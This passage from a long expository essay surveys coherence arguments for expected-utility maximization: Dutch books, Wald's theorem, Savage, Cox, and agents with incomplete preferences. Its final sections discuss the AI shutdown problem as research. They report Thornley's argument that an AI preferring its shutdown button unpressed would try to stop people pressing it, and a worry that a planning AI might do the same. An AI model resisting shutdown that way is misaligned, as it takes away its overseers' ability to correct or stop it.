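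Say the person's credences are 0.4 for a real hand, 0.1 for an illusion and 0.5 for no hand. If they see the illusion and conditionalize on there seeming to be a hand, their credence in a real hand rises to 0.8. A bookmaker who can recognize the illusion can exploit this. The bookmaker first sells them a ticket for 8 cents that pays 80 cents if there is an illusion. If there is one, the bookmaker then sells them a second ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the hand is real. The person loses 8 cents in every case, although they conditionalized on exactly what they learned.

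Matthias Hild showed in 1998 that the plan that avoids such losses is to conditionalize on the fact that one has learned E, rather than on E itself. Zendejas Medina replies that people need not carry out a plan when they can't tell that its condition holds. A poker player may plan to raise whenever they have the best hand at the table, but they aren't irrational for failing to do so when they can't see the other hands. A person under the illusion likewise can't tell that they have learned only how things seem.

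Bas van Fraassen pointed out another limit in 1989. The bookmaker chooses the evening's tickets according to how the agent will depart from 0.8 in the morning, so if the agent has made no plan, no strategy fixed in advance is certain to profit. Hájek notes that a bookmaker could still choose the right bets by luck, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument at most rules out planning to follow a rule other than conditionalization. It does not show that a rational agent always conditionalizes.

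### Whether a sure loss reveals a fault

An agent can avoid every Dutch book by refusing to bet. It may also never meet a bookmaker, or may meet a generous one. The agent with two credences of 0.6 would sell both tickets for a total of $1.20 as readily as it would buy them, and selling them would guarantee it a gain of 20 cents. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He replies that agents should accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. An agent with two credences of 0.5 would then also sell the tickets for $1.20, so inconsistent credences give no advantage in making sure gains.

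An agent can also lose out by refusing bets. Yudkowsky describes an agent whose credences in all the possible results of a coin toss add up to 0.9. Someone offers to give it 1.1 apples whichever result occurs, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and turns it down, although accepting would leave it with more apples for certain. Ramsey observed that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. An agent that acts at all therefore can't avoid gambles altogether, but it may never face the particular combination of gambles that would make it lose because of its inconsistency.

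Another difficulty is that someone may find each of two bets acceptable but not both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. The usual remedy is to measure the stakes in utility instead of money. Hájek objects that philosophers usually define utility through a representation theorem, which already supplies probabilities. If so, the Dutch book argument is unnecessary.

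Even a real loss may be a practical misfortune that doesn't show any fault in the agent's beliefs. David Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. The threat would give people a reason to obey those laws, but no reason to think their beliefs mistaken. Skyrms, following Ramsey, answers that the betting loss only illustrates an existing inconsistency in how the agent values bets. The rain ticket and the dry ticket together pay exactly $1 in any weather, so an agent that pays $1.20 for the pair but $1 for a dollar values the same payoff in two different ways.

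This reply assumes that the agent values the pair of tickets at the sum of their separate prices, which the person with the bus fare does not, and it traces the fault to how the agent values things. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), looks for a fault in the beliefs themselves, such as being more confident in P than in "P or Q". He asks which bets an agent's beliefs would justify if the agent cared only about money, and argues that beliefs which justify a sure loss are defective even in an agent who also cares about other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the loss comes from combining those beliefs with a desire for money, so it does not show that the beliefs alone are at fault.

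Someone who has no idea whether a mathematical conjecture is true may reasonably give it a credence of 0.5. They will then sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true. If it is a theorem, they are certain to lose 50 cents. They could avoid the loss by guessing that the conjecture is certain, but that would fit their evidence less well than a credence of 0.5. Any reasoner that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows is vulnerable to the same kind of loss.

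The objection about belief matters less for predicting what an AI will do. If its credences only describe its choices, paying $1.20 for a certain dollar is a flaw in those choices, whatever the system believes. The objection about refusing bets matters more, because the prediction depends on the AI facing real situations in which inconsistent choices lead to losses.

### Wald's complete class theorem

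In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald found a way to derive probabilities without a bookmaker. Yudkowsky calls Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for expected utility, but admits he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The version with finitely many states and actions is fairly easy to follow.

Suppose a farmer does not know whether the coming year will be wet or dry. The table gives the utility of each way of using a field. The farmer's prior, *p*, is the probability the farmer assigns to a wet year before seeing any evidence.

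| Use of the field | Wet year | Dry year | Expected utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4 | 0 | 4*p* | *p* is at least 0.75 |
| Millet | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − *p*) | *p* is at most 0.25 |
| Maize | 3 | 3 | 3 | *p* is from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

Each of the three crops is best for some prior, but planting nothing never is. It is also a dominated strategy, because maize is better in both wet and dry years. Even without maize, tossing a coin to choose between rice and millet would have an expected utility of 2 in either kind of year, so the coin toss would still dominate planting nothing, although neither rice nor millet does so alone.

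The theorem generalizes this pattern. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can choose at random between strategies, then every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some prior. Conversely, a strategy that maximizes expected utility is undominated if the prior gives every state a positive probability. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* point out that this can fail when the prior gives some state zero probability. For example, a farmer who is certain of a wet year has no reason to prefer rice to a crop that yields 4 in a wet year and −1 in a dry one, even though rice dominates that crop.

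*Complete Class* (Abram Demski, 2018) gives a geometric proof. Each option is a point on a graph, with its utility in a wet year on the horizontal axis and its utility in a dry year on the vertical axis. Choosing at random between two options produces the points on the line between them, so the available strategies fill a solid shape with no dents. If a strategy is undominated, no available point lies above and to the right of it, so some straight line through the strategy's point has the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line is the rate at which the farmer trades utility in one kind of year for utility in the other, and this rate determines the prior.

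The same reasoning explains why an agent should use one prior for different choices. Suppose a farmer with two fields plants rice in one and millet in the other. Each choice is consistent with some prior, but no single prior is consistent with both, because rice requires *p* to be at least 0.75 and millet requires it to be at most 0.25. If the farmer's total utility is the sum of the utilities from the two fields, the farmer gets 4 in either kind of year, while planting maize in both fields would have given 6.

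Wald's theorem also applies to strategies that respond to evidence. In an example from *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, an agent sees the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns and guesses which urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The loss from a wrong guess is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. The agent has eight possible strategies that make a fixed guess for each colour.

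| Colours after which the agent guesses urn 1 | Expected loss if it is urn 1 | Expected loss if it is urn 2 | Prior for urn 1 that makes this best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | Up to 0.15 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Green or blue | 1 | 3.6 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| All | 0 | 6 | 0.71 or more |
| Green or red | 2 | 3.6 | None |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 | None |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 | None |
| Blue or red | 7 | 4.8 | None |

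Only the last four strategies are dominated. Guessing urn 1 after green or blue is better than guessing it after green or red, and guessing it after green alone is better than the other three.

For an agent that begins with a prior of 0.5, the best strategy is to guess urn 1 only after green. An agent that conditionalizes on the colour makes the same guesses. After blue, for example, its credence in urn 1 is 1/3, so guessing urn 1 has an expected loss of (2/3) × 6 = 4. Guessing urn 2 has a lower expected loss of (1/3) × 10, or about 3.3, so the agent guesses urn 2. Wald's theorem gives a reason that does not depend on bets to act as if one conditionalizes. Like Lewis's argument, however, it relies on evaluating a whole plan from the point of view the agent had before the evidence.

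The theorem derives the prior but assumes the utilities in the farmer's table, and it also assumes that an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2. An agent that squares probabilities, like the one in the Allais example, would instead value the coin toss between rice and millet at 0.5² × 4 = 1 in either kind of year, which is no better than planting nothing. Demski sketches a way to assume less by treating the result of the coin toss as part of the state of the world, so that "wet year, heads" and "wet year, tails" are different states. He then derives the utilities within each state from a weakened set of von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

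### Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey, and Cox

Savage's theorem, published in 1954, derives probabilities and utilities together. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and the agent must rank all acts completely and transitively. When it compares two acts, it must ignore the states in which they have the same outcome. This requirement, called the sure-thing principle, serves as the independence condition. The agent's ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state, and its preference between betting on one event or another must not depend on the prize. Savage also assumed that the agent can divide the world into states as improbable as it likes. An agent that meets these conditions maximizes expected utility with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

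In Richard Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, which the agent ranks by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem in the 1960s. The theorem requires the ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous. If two propositions exclude each other, the proposition that one or the other is true must rank between them. A further axiom ensures that comparisons between such combinations consistently show which propositions the agent thinks equally likely. Propositions must also be divisible into more specific ones without end. It follows that the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Preferences determine less here than in Savage's theory, because several probability functions fit the same ranking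 unless desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Richard Cox's 1946 theorem derives probabilities without assuming anything about preferences. Cox assumed that a real number measures how plausible each proposition is, given some information. The plausibility of "A and B" must depend only on the plausibility of A and that of B given A, and the plausibility of "not A" must depend only on that of A. Different ways of working out the same plausibility must give the same result. Under some technical conditions, the numbers become probabilities after a change of scale. Arbital emphasizes the requirement that an agent end up with the same beliefs whichever of two pieces of evidence it sees first. An agent that records its beliefs as odds can meet these conditions, and the change of scale turns odds of 3 to 1 into a probability of 0.75.

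Neither these three theorems nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's involves a loss. Only the Dutch book theorems, with their sure losses, and Wald's theorem, with its dominated strategies, connect inconsistency to something the agent gives up. Thornley denies that even these are coherence theorems.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that critics are wrong to target the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, because the argument rests on results such as Wald's and Savage's, which derive probabilities instead of assuming them. He summarizes these results as proving that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or wastes resources. This summary fits Wald's theorem if the utilities are already given, but not Savage's, which derives both probabilities and utilities but doesn't involve waste. Neither theorem shows that a system must have both probabilities and utilities to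 avoid waste.

Wentworth believes that nobody has yet found the real coherence theorem. Like Yudkowsky, he is persuaded mainly by the number of separate results that point towards expected utility. That agreement is weaker evidence if the results share a questionable assumption, and most of them assume completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two options. Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey list it among their axioms, and Wald's numerical utilities imply it. The Dutch book theorem similarly assumes that the agent will buy and sell a ticket at the same price.

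Suppose instead that an agent will pay up to 40 cents for either the rain ticket or the dry ticket, and will sell either for 60 cents or more. If it buys both, it pays at most 80 cents for a guaranteed dollar. If it sells both, it collects at least $1.20 and pays out $1. No combination of these trades guarantees the agent a loss, although no single credence in rain fits its prices.

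## Agents with incomplete preferences that avoid loss

An agent that pays at most 40 cents for the rain ticket and sells it for no less than 60 does not prefer the ticket to 50 cents, or 50 cents to the ticket. It is not indifferent between them either, because then it would sell the ticket for 51 cents, which it refuses to do. If an AI could treat all its choices this way, it could avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility. Writers on AI have argued since 2023 over whether it could.

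### Indifference and preferential gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes two ways of having no preference between options. The first is indifference, which ends with any improvement to one option, however small. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollars prefers neither, but will prefer one if we add a dollar to it. The second is a preferential gap, which survives a small improvement to one option. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

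A utility function would have to give the album the same utility as the egg and also the same as the egg plus a dollar. But the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so no utility function can represent their preferences.

Being forced to choose does not make a person's preferences complete. Someone who takes the egg on some days and the album on others shows only that they don't prefer either one to the other. If they also sometimes refuse to trade the album for the egg and a dollar, they are not indifferent, because an indifferent person would always accept the trade.

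Gaps in preferences arise when options differ in several ways that matter. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone choosing between careers in law and poetry. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, but the person has no exact rate at which to trade pay for fulfilment. Adding a dollar to the lawyer's salary would not make them prefer law, although a large enough raise might.

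### A pump that the agent can decline

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against incomplete preferences in 1997. Suppose the egg's owner prefers neither the egg nor the album to the other, and a dollar more or less on either side would not change that. An exploiter offers to swap the album for the egg. The owner may accept, since they do not prefer the egg to the album. The exploiter then offers to swap back for a dollar. The owner may accept again, since they do not prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less. They then have the egg they started with and one dollar less.

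The owner's preferences permit this loss but do not require it, because the owner could refuse either offer without giving up anything they prefer. In a forcing money pump, the agent's preferences require each losing step, so this pump is not a forcing one.

Thornley argues that owners can protect themselves with a simple policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. An owner who swapped the egg for the album has turned down the egg, so they will not take the egg minus a dollar. They keep the album and lose nothing.

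Thornley also gives a short proof that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and can use backward induction.

1. If the agent goes on, it does not prefer A to both B and C. Otherwise it would have foreseen a worse result and taken A.
2. Suppose the policy then makes it act against a preference. The policy must rule out B, because the agent prefers A to B, and leave it with C, although it prefers B to C.
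3. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. It therefore prefers A to both B and C, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning extends to choices with more options. Thornley concludes that an agent can fail to maximize expected utility without any risk of following a dominated strategy. The theorems that writers on AI cite don't contradict this, because each one leaves out dominated strategies, constrains only credences, or assumes complete preferences.

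A reader pointed out that the policy is too strict when the agent learns something between choices. Suppose it turns down $10 in favor of a lottery ticket, the ticket wins nothing, and someone then offers it $9. The policy would stop it from taking the $9, even though the loss would be due to bad luck and not to its preferences. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved between choices.

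The assumption of transitivity is harder to defend. A traveller might prefer Berkeley to San Jose and San Jose to San Francisco, but have a preferential gap between Berkeley and San Francisco. If offered either of those two for free, the traveller may pick San Francisco, then pay a penny to move to San Jose and another to move to Berkeley. The policy would prevent this loss only by making them refuse to move to San Jose, which they prefer to San Francisco.

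A traveller who foresees these offers will choose Berkeley at once. But as another reader observed, they would choose it even if it cost a penny, because refusing would lead to Berkeley minus two pennies. Without the later offers, they might have chosen San Francisco. In effect, they pay to avoid having more options. Thornley agrees that this seems irrational but denies that it is a dominated strategy, because no other outcome available to the traveller was better than Berkeley minus a penny. Thornley has also become less sure that it is reasonable to assume advanced AI will know its trades in advance. Without that assumption, the traveller's losses may be a reason to expect AI to have transitive preferences, even if they are incomplete.

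### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Thornley's policy makes a choice depend on an option that is no longer available. When the owner decides whether to keep the album, they can no longer have the egg without paying. Gustafsson holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, the same assumption that supports his case for independence. He uses it to argue that the first swap is irrational:

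1. Taking the egg minus a dollar instead of the album cannot be irrational, because the owner does not prefer the album.
2. Making both swaps is irrational, because it leaves the owner a dollar poorer for nothing.
3. A series of choices is irrational only if at least one choice in it is. The first swap must therefore be the irrational one.

This gives a general rule of precaution. An agent offered A must take it if the alternative is a choice between a slightly worse version of A and some B that it cannot compare with either version. The rule makes a forcing pump possible. In a version with the egg and the album, the owner hears at most four offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealings. A difference of $2 is not enough to make the owner prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. The table is again easiest to read from the bottom row up.

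| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg minus $1 | A choice between the egg minus $2 and the album | Accept, by the rule |
| Second: pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg minus $2 | Album | Either |
| Third: swap the egg for the album | Album | A choice between the album minus $1 and the egg | Accept, by the rule |
| Fourth: swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Album minus $1 | Egg | Either |

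The owner pays $1 to keep an egg that they could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

An owner who follows Thornley's policy also escapes this pump. After refusing the album, they would not accept the album minus a dollar, so they can safely refuse the third offer. After refusing to pay $1 for the egg, they would not pay $2, so they can safely refuse the first offer too. Thornley adds that a prediction about AI needs a different premise from Gustafsson's, namely that an advanced AI's choices will in fact ignore options it can no longer reach. This premise is false of any AI that follows the policy.

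The policy also requires less than resolute choice does. The egg's owner does not give up anything they prefer to the album by keeping it, so Gustafsson's criticism of resolute agents does not apply to the owner.

One of Thornley's readers objected that the rule of precaution treats a preferential gap like indifference. Suppose someone can have a banana now or wait and choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The rule requires them to take the first banana, however unlikely they are to pick the worse one later. A tiny risk of picking the worse one would be enough to decide this if they were indifferent between apples and bananas, but small differences between the options do not decide it if they have a gap. Francis and Gustafsson themselves accept that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against circular preferences.

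### Domination and outward behaviour

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the title of Thornley's essay. He argued that the results it lists are real theorems about coherence, even if their assumptions don't always hold, and that Thornley's reasoning would also let someone deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley replied that he used the term "coherence theorem" as earlier writers on AI had, and that under a looser definition the theorems exist but do not support the prediction about AI. Habryka's objection to the term doesn't answer that reply, so the remaining dispute is about completeness.

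Habryka found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and economically useful system without it. Another reader suggested three. Ranking every pair of options might take too many resources, or a system might learn human values, including the gaps in them. Developers might also train a system to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever trades it was offered.

Yudkowsky replied with a brief argument for completeness. If an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent will have no reason to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy does have a reason to object. Yudkowsky then said that the issue is whether the agent is dominated, not whether a utility function represents it. Nobody can exploit a rock, but only because it wants nothing, so he asked for an example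 of an agent that steers the future and is neither coherent nor dominated.

Thornley answered that a rock is a poor comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. The egg's owner does have preferences and acts on them. They always take an egg with a dollar over an egg without one, sometimes choose the egg and sometimes the album, and never pay to get back what they gave up. This small example does not establish that a very capable system could behave this way across all its decisions.

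Charlie Steiner, another reader, argued that the agent Thornley describes will eventually look from the outside as if it has complete preferences. It remembers which options it has turned down and acts consistently with those choices, so an observer may see an agent with a settled ranking. Lucius Bushnaq added that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so if an agent's choices fit a utility function, it does not matter how the agent arrives at them.

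Thornley answers that we use a coherence argument to predict how agents will change their behaviour to avoid losses, and we can't make that prediction until we specify what the agent has preferences about. Once we specify that it has preferences over eggs and albums, rather than whole histories of trading, we can detect gaps in those preferences by observing which trades it accepts and refuses.

Steiner's point is stronger over long periods. Once an agent has chosen the egg over the album, it must act as if it preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. It can still lack a preference between the egg and the album, or between the egg and the album plus a dollar. But Thornley concedes that after enough varied choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete. Depending on the choices it faces, this might take a very long time or never happen.

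### Committees and contracts

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) proposed a different model of incomplete preferences. A person might like pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms best, but refuse to trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. We can describe this person as a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms. Each member has a utility function and can veto any trade that makes them worse off. Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options.

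His main real-world example is a financial market. The trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades. The market's preferences therefore vary with its history, and no single utility function describes them, even if nobody can exploit the market.

The egg's owner can avoid Chang's pump by keeping what they have unless they are offered something better. But as Thornley points out, this policy fails when the later offer improves on the egg. If the exploiter offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the owner refuses the first swap and misses the chance to gain a dollar.

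In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell used this weakness to argue that agents with preferential gaps will tend to remove them. Wentworth credits Nate Soares with persuading him that his earlier essay was wrong. In their example, John and David share a pizza. Strangers offer them replacements at random, and either can veto a trade.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
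|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could do better by agreeing in advance that John will accept trades of mushroom for anchovy and David will accept trades of anchovy for pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can randomize their promises to keep the bargain fair.

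Suppose that, over 100 evenings with one offer each, they expect to be offered anchovy for mushroom 30 times and pepperoni for anchovy 60 times. John promises to accept every offer of anchovy for mushroom, and David promises to accept half the offers of pepperoni for anchovy. On average they gain 30 anchovy pizzas and give up 30, so the net effect is to trade 30 mushroom pizzas for 30 pepperoni. John loses 30 units of utility on the first kind of trade and gains 60 on the second, while David gains 60 on the first and loses 30 on the second, so each ends up 30 units better off.

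Wentworth and Lorell generalize from this case. Suppose an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. It can add a preference for C over A and one for B over C, each with a probability chosen so that it ends up with C as often as before, B more often and A less often. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function already describes the agent's choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to commit to complete ones.

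They acknowledge that the model is incomplete. John and David consider only the current offer when they trade, but look ahead when they make their agreement. The two must also agree about which offers are likely, and the construction can fail if a necessary trade has no chance of being offered.

Thornley replied that the agent can avoid the loss by planning. Under what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David know that pepperoni will follow anchovy, they can follow the rule and avoid ending up with mushroom, so they don't need complete preferences. If they don't know, they won't realize they missed the pepperoni, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

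Thornley also argues that committing to a preference does not always reduce the chance of loss. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B and must choose one. With probability one half, choosing B would lead to an offer of a better version of A. Otherwise, choosing A would lead to an offer of a better version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p* and then keeps what it has, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. Committing to either option changes *p* but leaves the chance of loss at one half.

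Wentworth answered that real agents lie between these cases. They have some idea of which trades they might be offered but don't know which they will be, and small decision trees with known offers model their situation poorly. Thornley replied that the Caprice Rule also works with probabilities. If pepperoni has an even chance of being offered later, accepting anchovy amounts to accepting a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. The agent may prefer that gamble to mushroom, prefer mushroom to the gamble, or prefer neither, and in each case it can choose without following a dominated strategy.

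This reply applies only when the agent itself can work out what gambles its choices amount to. An agent without that foresight could still be shaped by a designer or training process that has it. Thornley accepts that such a designer might have reason to give the agent complete preferences, but points out that a designer who wanted the agent's preferences to be incomplete could keep them that way.

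### Planning without complete preferences

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gave the case for such agents a formal basis. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to. Chang's pump causes a loss that the agent's preferences permit but don't force.

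Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps. The agent first rules out every plan that is worse than another it could still follow, and any plan it ranks equal to one it has ruled out. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another acceptable plan it had earlier. For the owner who now holds the album, the first step rules out neither the album nor the egg minus a dollar. The second rules out the egg minus a dollar, because the owner could have kept the egg. Since the second step only chooses among plans that pass the first, the agent never has to choose a plan it likes less than another available one.

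The propositions do not require full transitivity. They assume only that the agent's preferences contain no circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Under that condition, Petersen proves the following:

- When outcomes are certain, even an agent that never looks ahead avoids every pump in which its preferences force it to lose. Gustafsson's pump is no counterexample, because it relies on the rule of precaution as well as on the agent's preferences.
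- An agent that makes a fresh plan at each step and follows Dynamic Strong Maximality never ends up with something worse than it could have had. The result extends to uncertain outcomes, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that combines the rule with backward induction is protected even when probabilities do depend on its plans. Without the second step of the rule, backward induction is not enough.

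These results also show where Wentworth and Lorell's argument fails as a general claim. Their committee considers only the next trade and gives up its current pizza only for one it prefers. An agent that plans by a different rule can avoid dominated strategies and still keep the gaps in its preferences.

Petersen then considers whether such an agent would eventually choose as if its preferences were complete, a worry the essay calls trammelling. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this would not happen to an agent that knows all its possible future choices. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay, because it could have gone to the water instead and might do so next time.

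Treating the gap as hidden indifference also leads to false predictions. If the egg's owner were indifferent between the album and the egg plus a dollar, they would always choose the album plus a dollar over the egg plus a dollar, whereas an owner with a gap might choose either.

An agent that meets choices it had not imagined is a harder case. Suppose the owner takes the album, believing the dealings are over, and is then offered the egg minus a dollar. They must keep the album to avoid a loss, even though they have no preference between the two. Unexpected offers can therefore remove some of the agent's freedom.

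Petersen proves limits on how far this can go when chance plays no part. If the new choices involve no new outcomes, the agent stays as free as it was. If they do, we can sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. At least one outcome in each class then remains open to it. For example, if one class contains eggs with various sums of money and the other contains albums with various sums, the agent can always choose freely between the egg with the most money and the album with the most money.

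This last result requires comparability to be transitive, but with many gaps in human preferences it is not. Someone may be able to compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and the egg plus a million dollars with the album, but not the egg with the album. The outcomes then do not divide into separate classes, so the proof does not guarantee that the gap will remain.

Wentworth's main objection is that Petersen has moved the completion of preferences to the start. An agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. In a discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a reader similarly suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it had drawn one utility function at random at the start and followed it from then on. Thornley thought this sounded right and pointed to a similar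 theorem.

The geometric proof of Wald's theorem explains why this is plausible. If we put John's and David's expected utilities on the axes in place of wet and dry years, the same reasoning shows that any undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of the two, as long as the committee can randomize. Within a single known problem, an observer could therefore describe the committee as maximizing one utility function. The theorem does not fix the weights, which could differ in the next problem. So incompleteness matters more for predicting which plan the agent will choose than for describing its behavior afterwards.

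### Gambles between careers

An agent with preferential gaps also needs a way to compare gambles. Francis and Gustafsson examine a type of case that Caspar Hare described in 2010, in which a coin toss determines someone's career.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet plus $1 | Lawyer plus $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives the same chances of the same careers, with an extra dollar in each, which seems to be a good reason to prefer it. But whichever way the coin lands, the person will not prefer what the sweetened gamble gives them to what the plain one would have given, because an extra dollar is not enough to make them prefer one career to the other. Some philosophers conclude that the person need not prefer the sweetened gamble.

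Francis and Gustafsson argue that they should. They introduce a third gamble that gives poetry on heads and law on tails, with no extra money. The sweetened gamble is a dollar better than this one whichever way the coin lands. If the person is indifferent between the third gamble and the plain one, transitivity implies that they prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

Francis and Gustafsson defend that indifference using outcomes that are easier to compare. Anyone should be indifferent between getting an apple if a coin lands heads and poison if it lands tails, and getting them the other way round. The same is true of an orange and poison. From transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, they prove that a person with these preferences must also be indifferent about which fruit they get on heads and which on tails, even if they cannot compare the two fruits. The argument has less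 force against an agent that violates independence, since such an agent may also reject the sure-thing principle.

Comparing gambles result by result can also produce circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers one gamble to another whenever the first is better for some results and worse for none, and it counts a gap in its preferences as neither better nor worse. The agent faces three gambles on a draw with three equally likely results.

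| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Egg plus $1 | Album | Egg |
| G2 | Egg | Egg plus $1 | Album |
| G3 | Album | Egg | Egg plus $1 |

The agent prefers G1 to G2 because G1 is better on the first result and the agent cannot compare the two on the others. For similar reasons it prefers G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, so it is vulnerable to the money pumps against circular preferences. Ryan Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues more generally that any plausible theory for agents with preference gaps will violate transitivity if it forbids them to disprefer an option that does no worse on any result. Thornley's proof assumes transitive strict preferences, so it would not apply to an AI that compared gambles this way.

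An agent with a gap between outcomes therefore need not have a gap between gambles on those outcomes. In another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples, someone can have a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, or an even chance of either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. They may not prefer the certain package to either of the others. But the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts should prefer the certain package.

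### AI that accepts shutdown

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise works competently. Thornley proved that an AI that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An AI that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

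Thornley proposes an AI that has preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but preferential gaps between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. The proposal uses gaps instead of indifference because a small advantage for either outcome would end indifference, while a gap could survive it. The AI would try to do its job well for as long as it was running, but would not give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. If every competent agent completed its preferences, an AI designed this way would eventually lose the gaps that made it safe.

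Wentworth's objection about plans is more serious here than in the case of the mule. An AI that arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the button might then stop people from pressing it. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replied that the freedom to choose among plans is only one part of Thornley's proposal. That freedom is meant to leave the AI with no reason to make one shutdown time more likely than another, and further conditions govern what the AI does when it is uncertain. Petersen had not yet worked out how Dynamic Strong Maximality would work with all those conditions, so the propositions about avoiding loss do not by themselves show that the AI would leave the button alone.

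Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which a robot learns what a person wants from the person's choices, and can then act, defer to the person or do nothing. Developers of language models commonly collect such choices by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. A person forced to choose between answers they cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such inconsistency makes the person look irrational to the robot, which can weaken its reason to defer to them. They conclude that the robot's model of human preferences must allow those preferences to be incomplete.

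Their solution to the shutdown problem gives the instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task. These preferences are complete but violate continuity, like those in the candy bar example. An agent with such preferences over gambles would give up any amount of useful work to reduce its chance of disobeying, however small the reduction.

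## What observed choices can and cannot reveal

Thornley points out that we can detect gaps in the egg owner's preferences only after specifying what those preferences are about. The same is true of the circles and reversals that money pumps exploit. If we describe an agent's choices as choices between whole histories of trading, all of these inconsistencies disappear.

### A utility function for any behaviour

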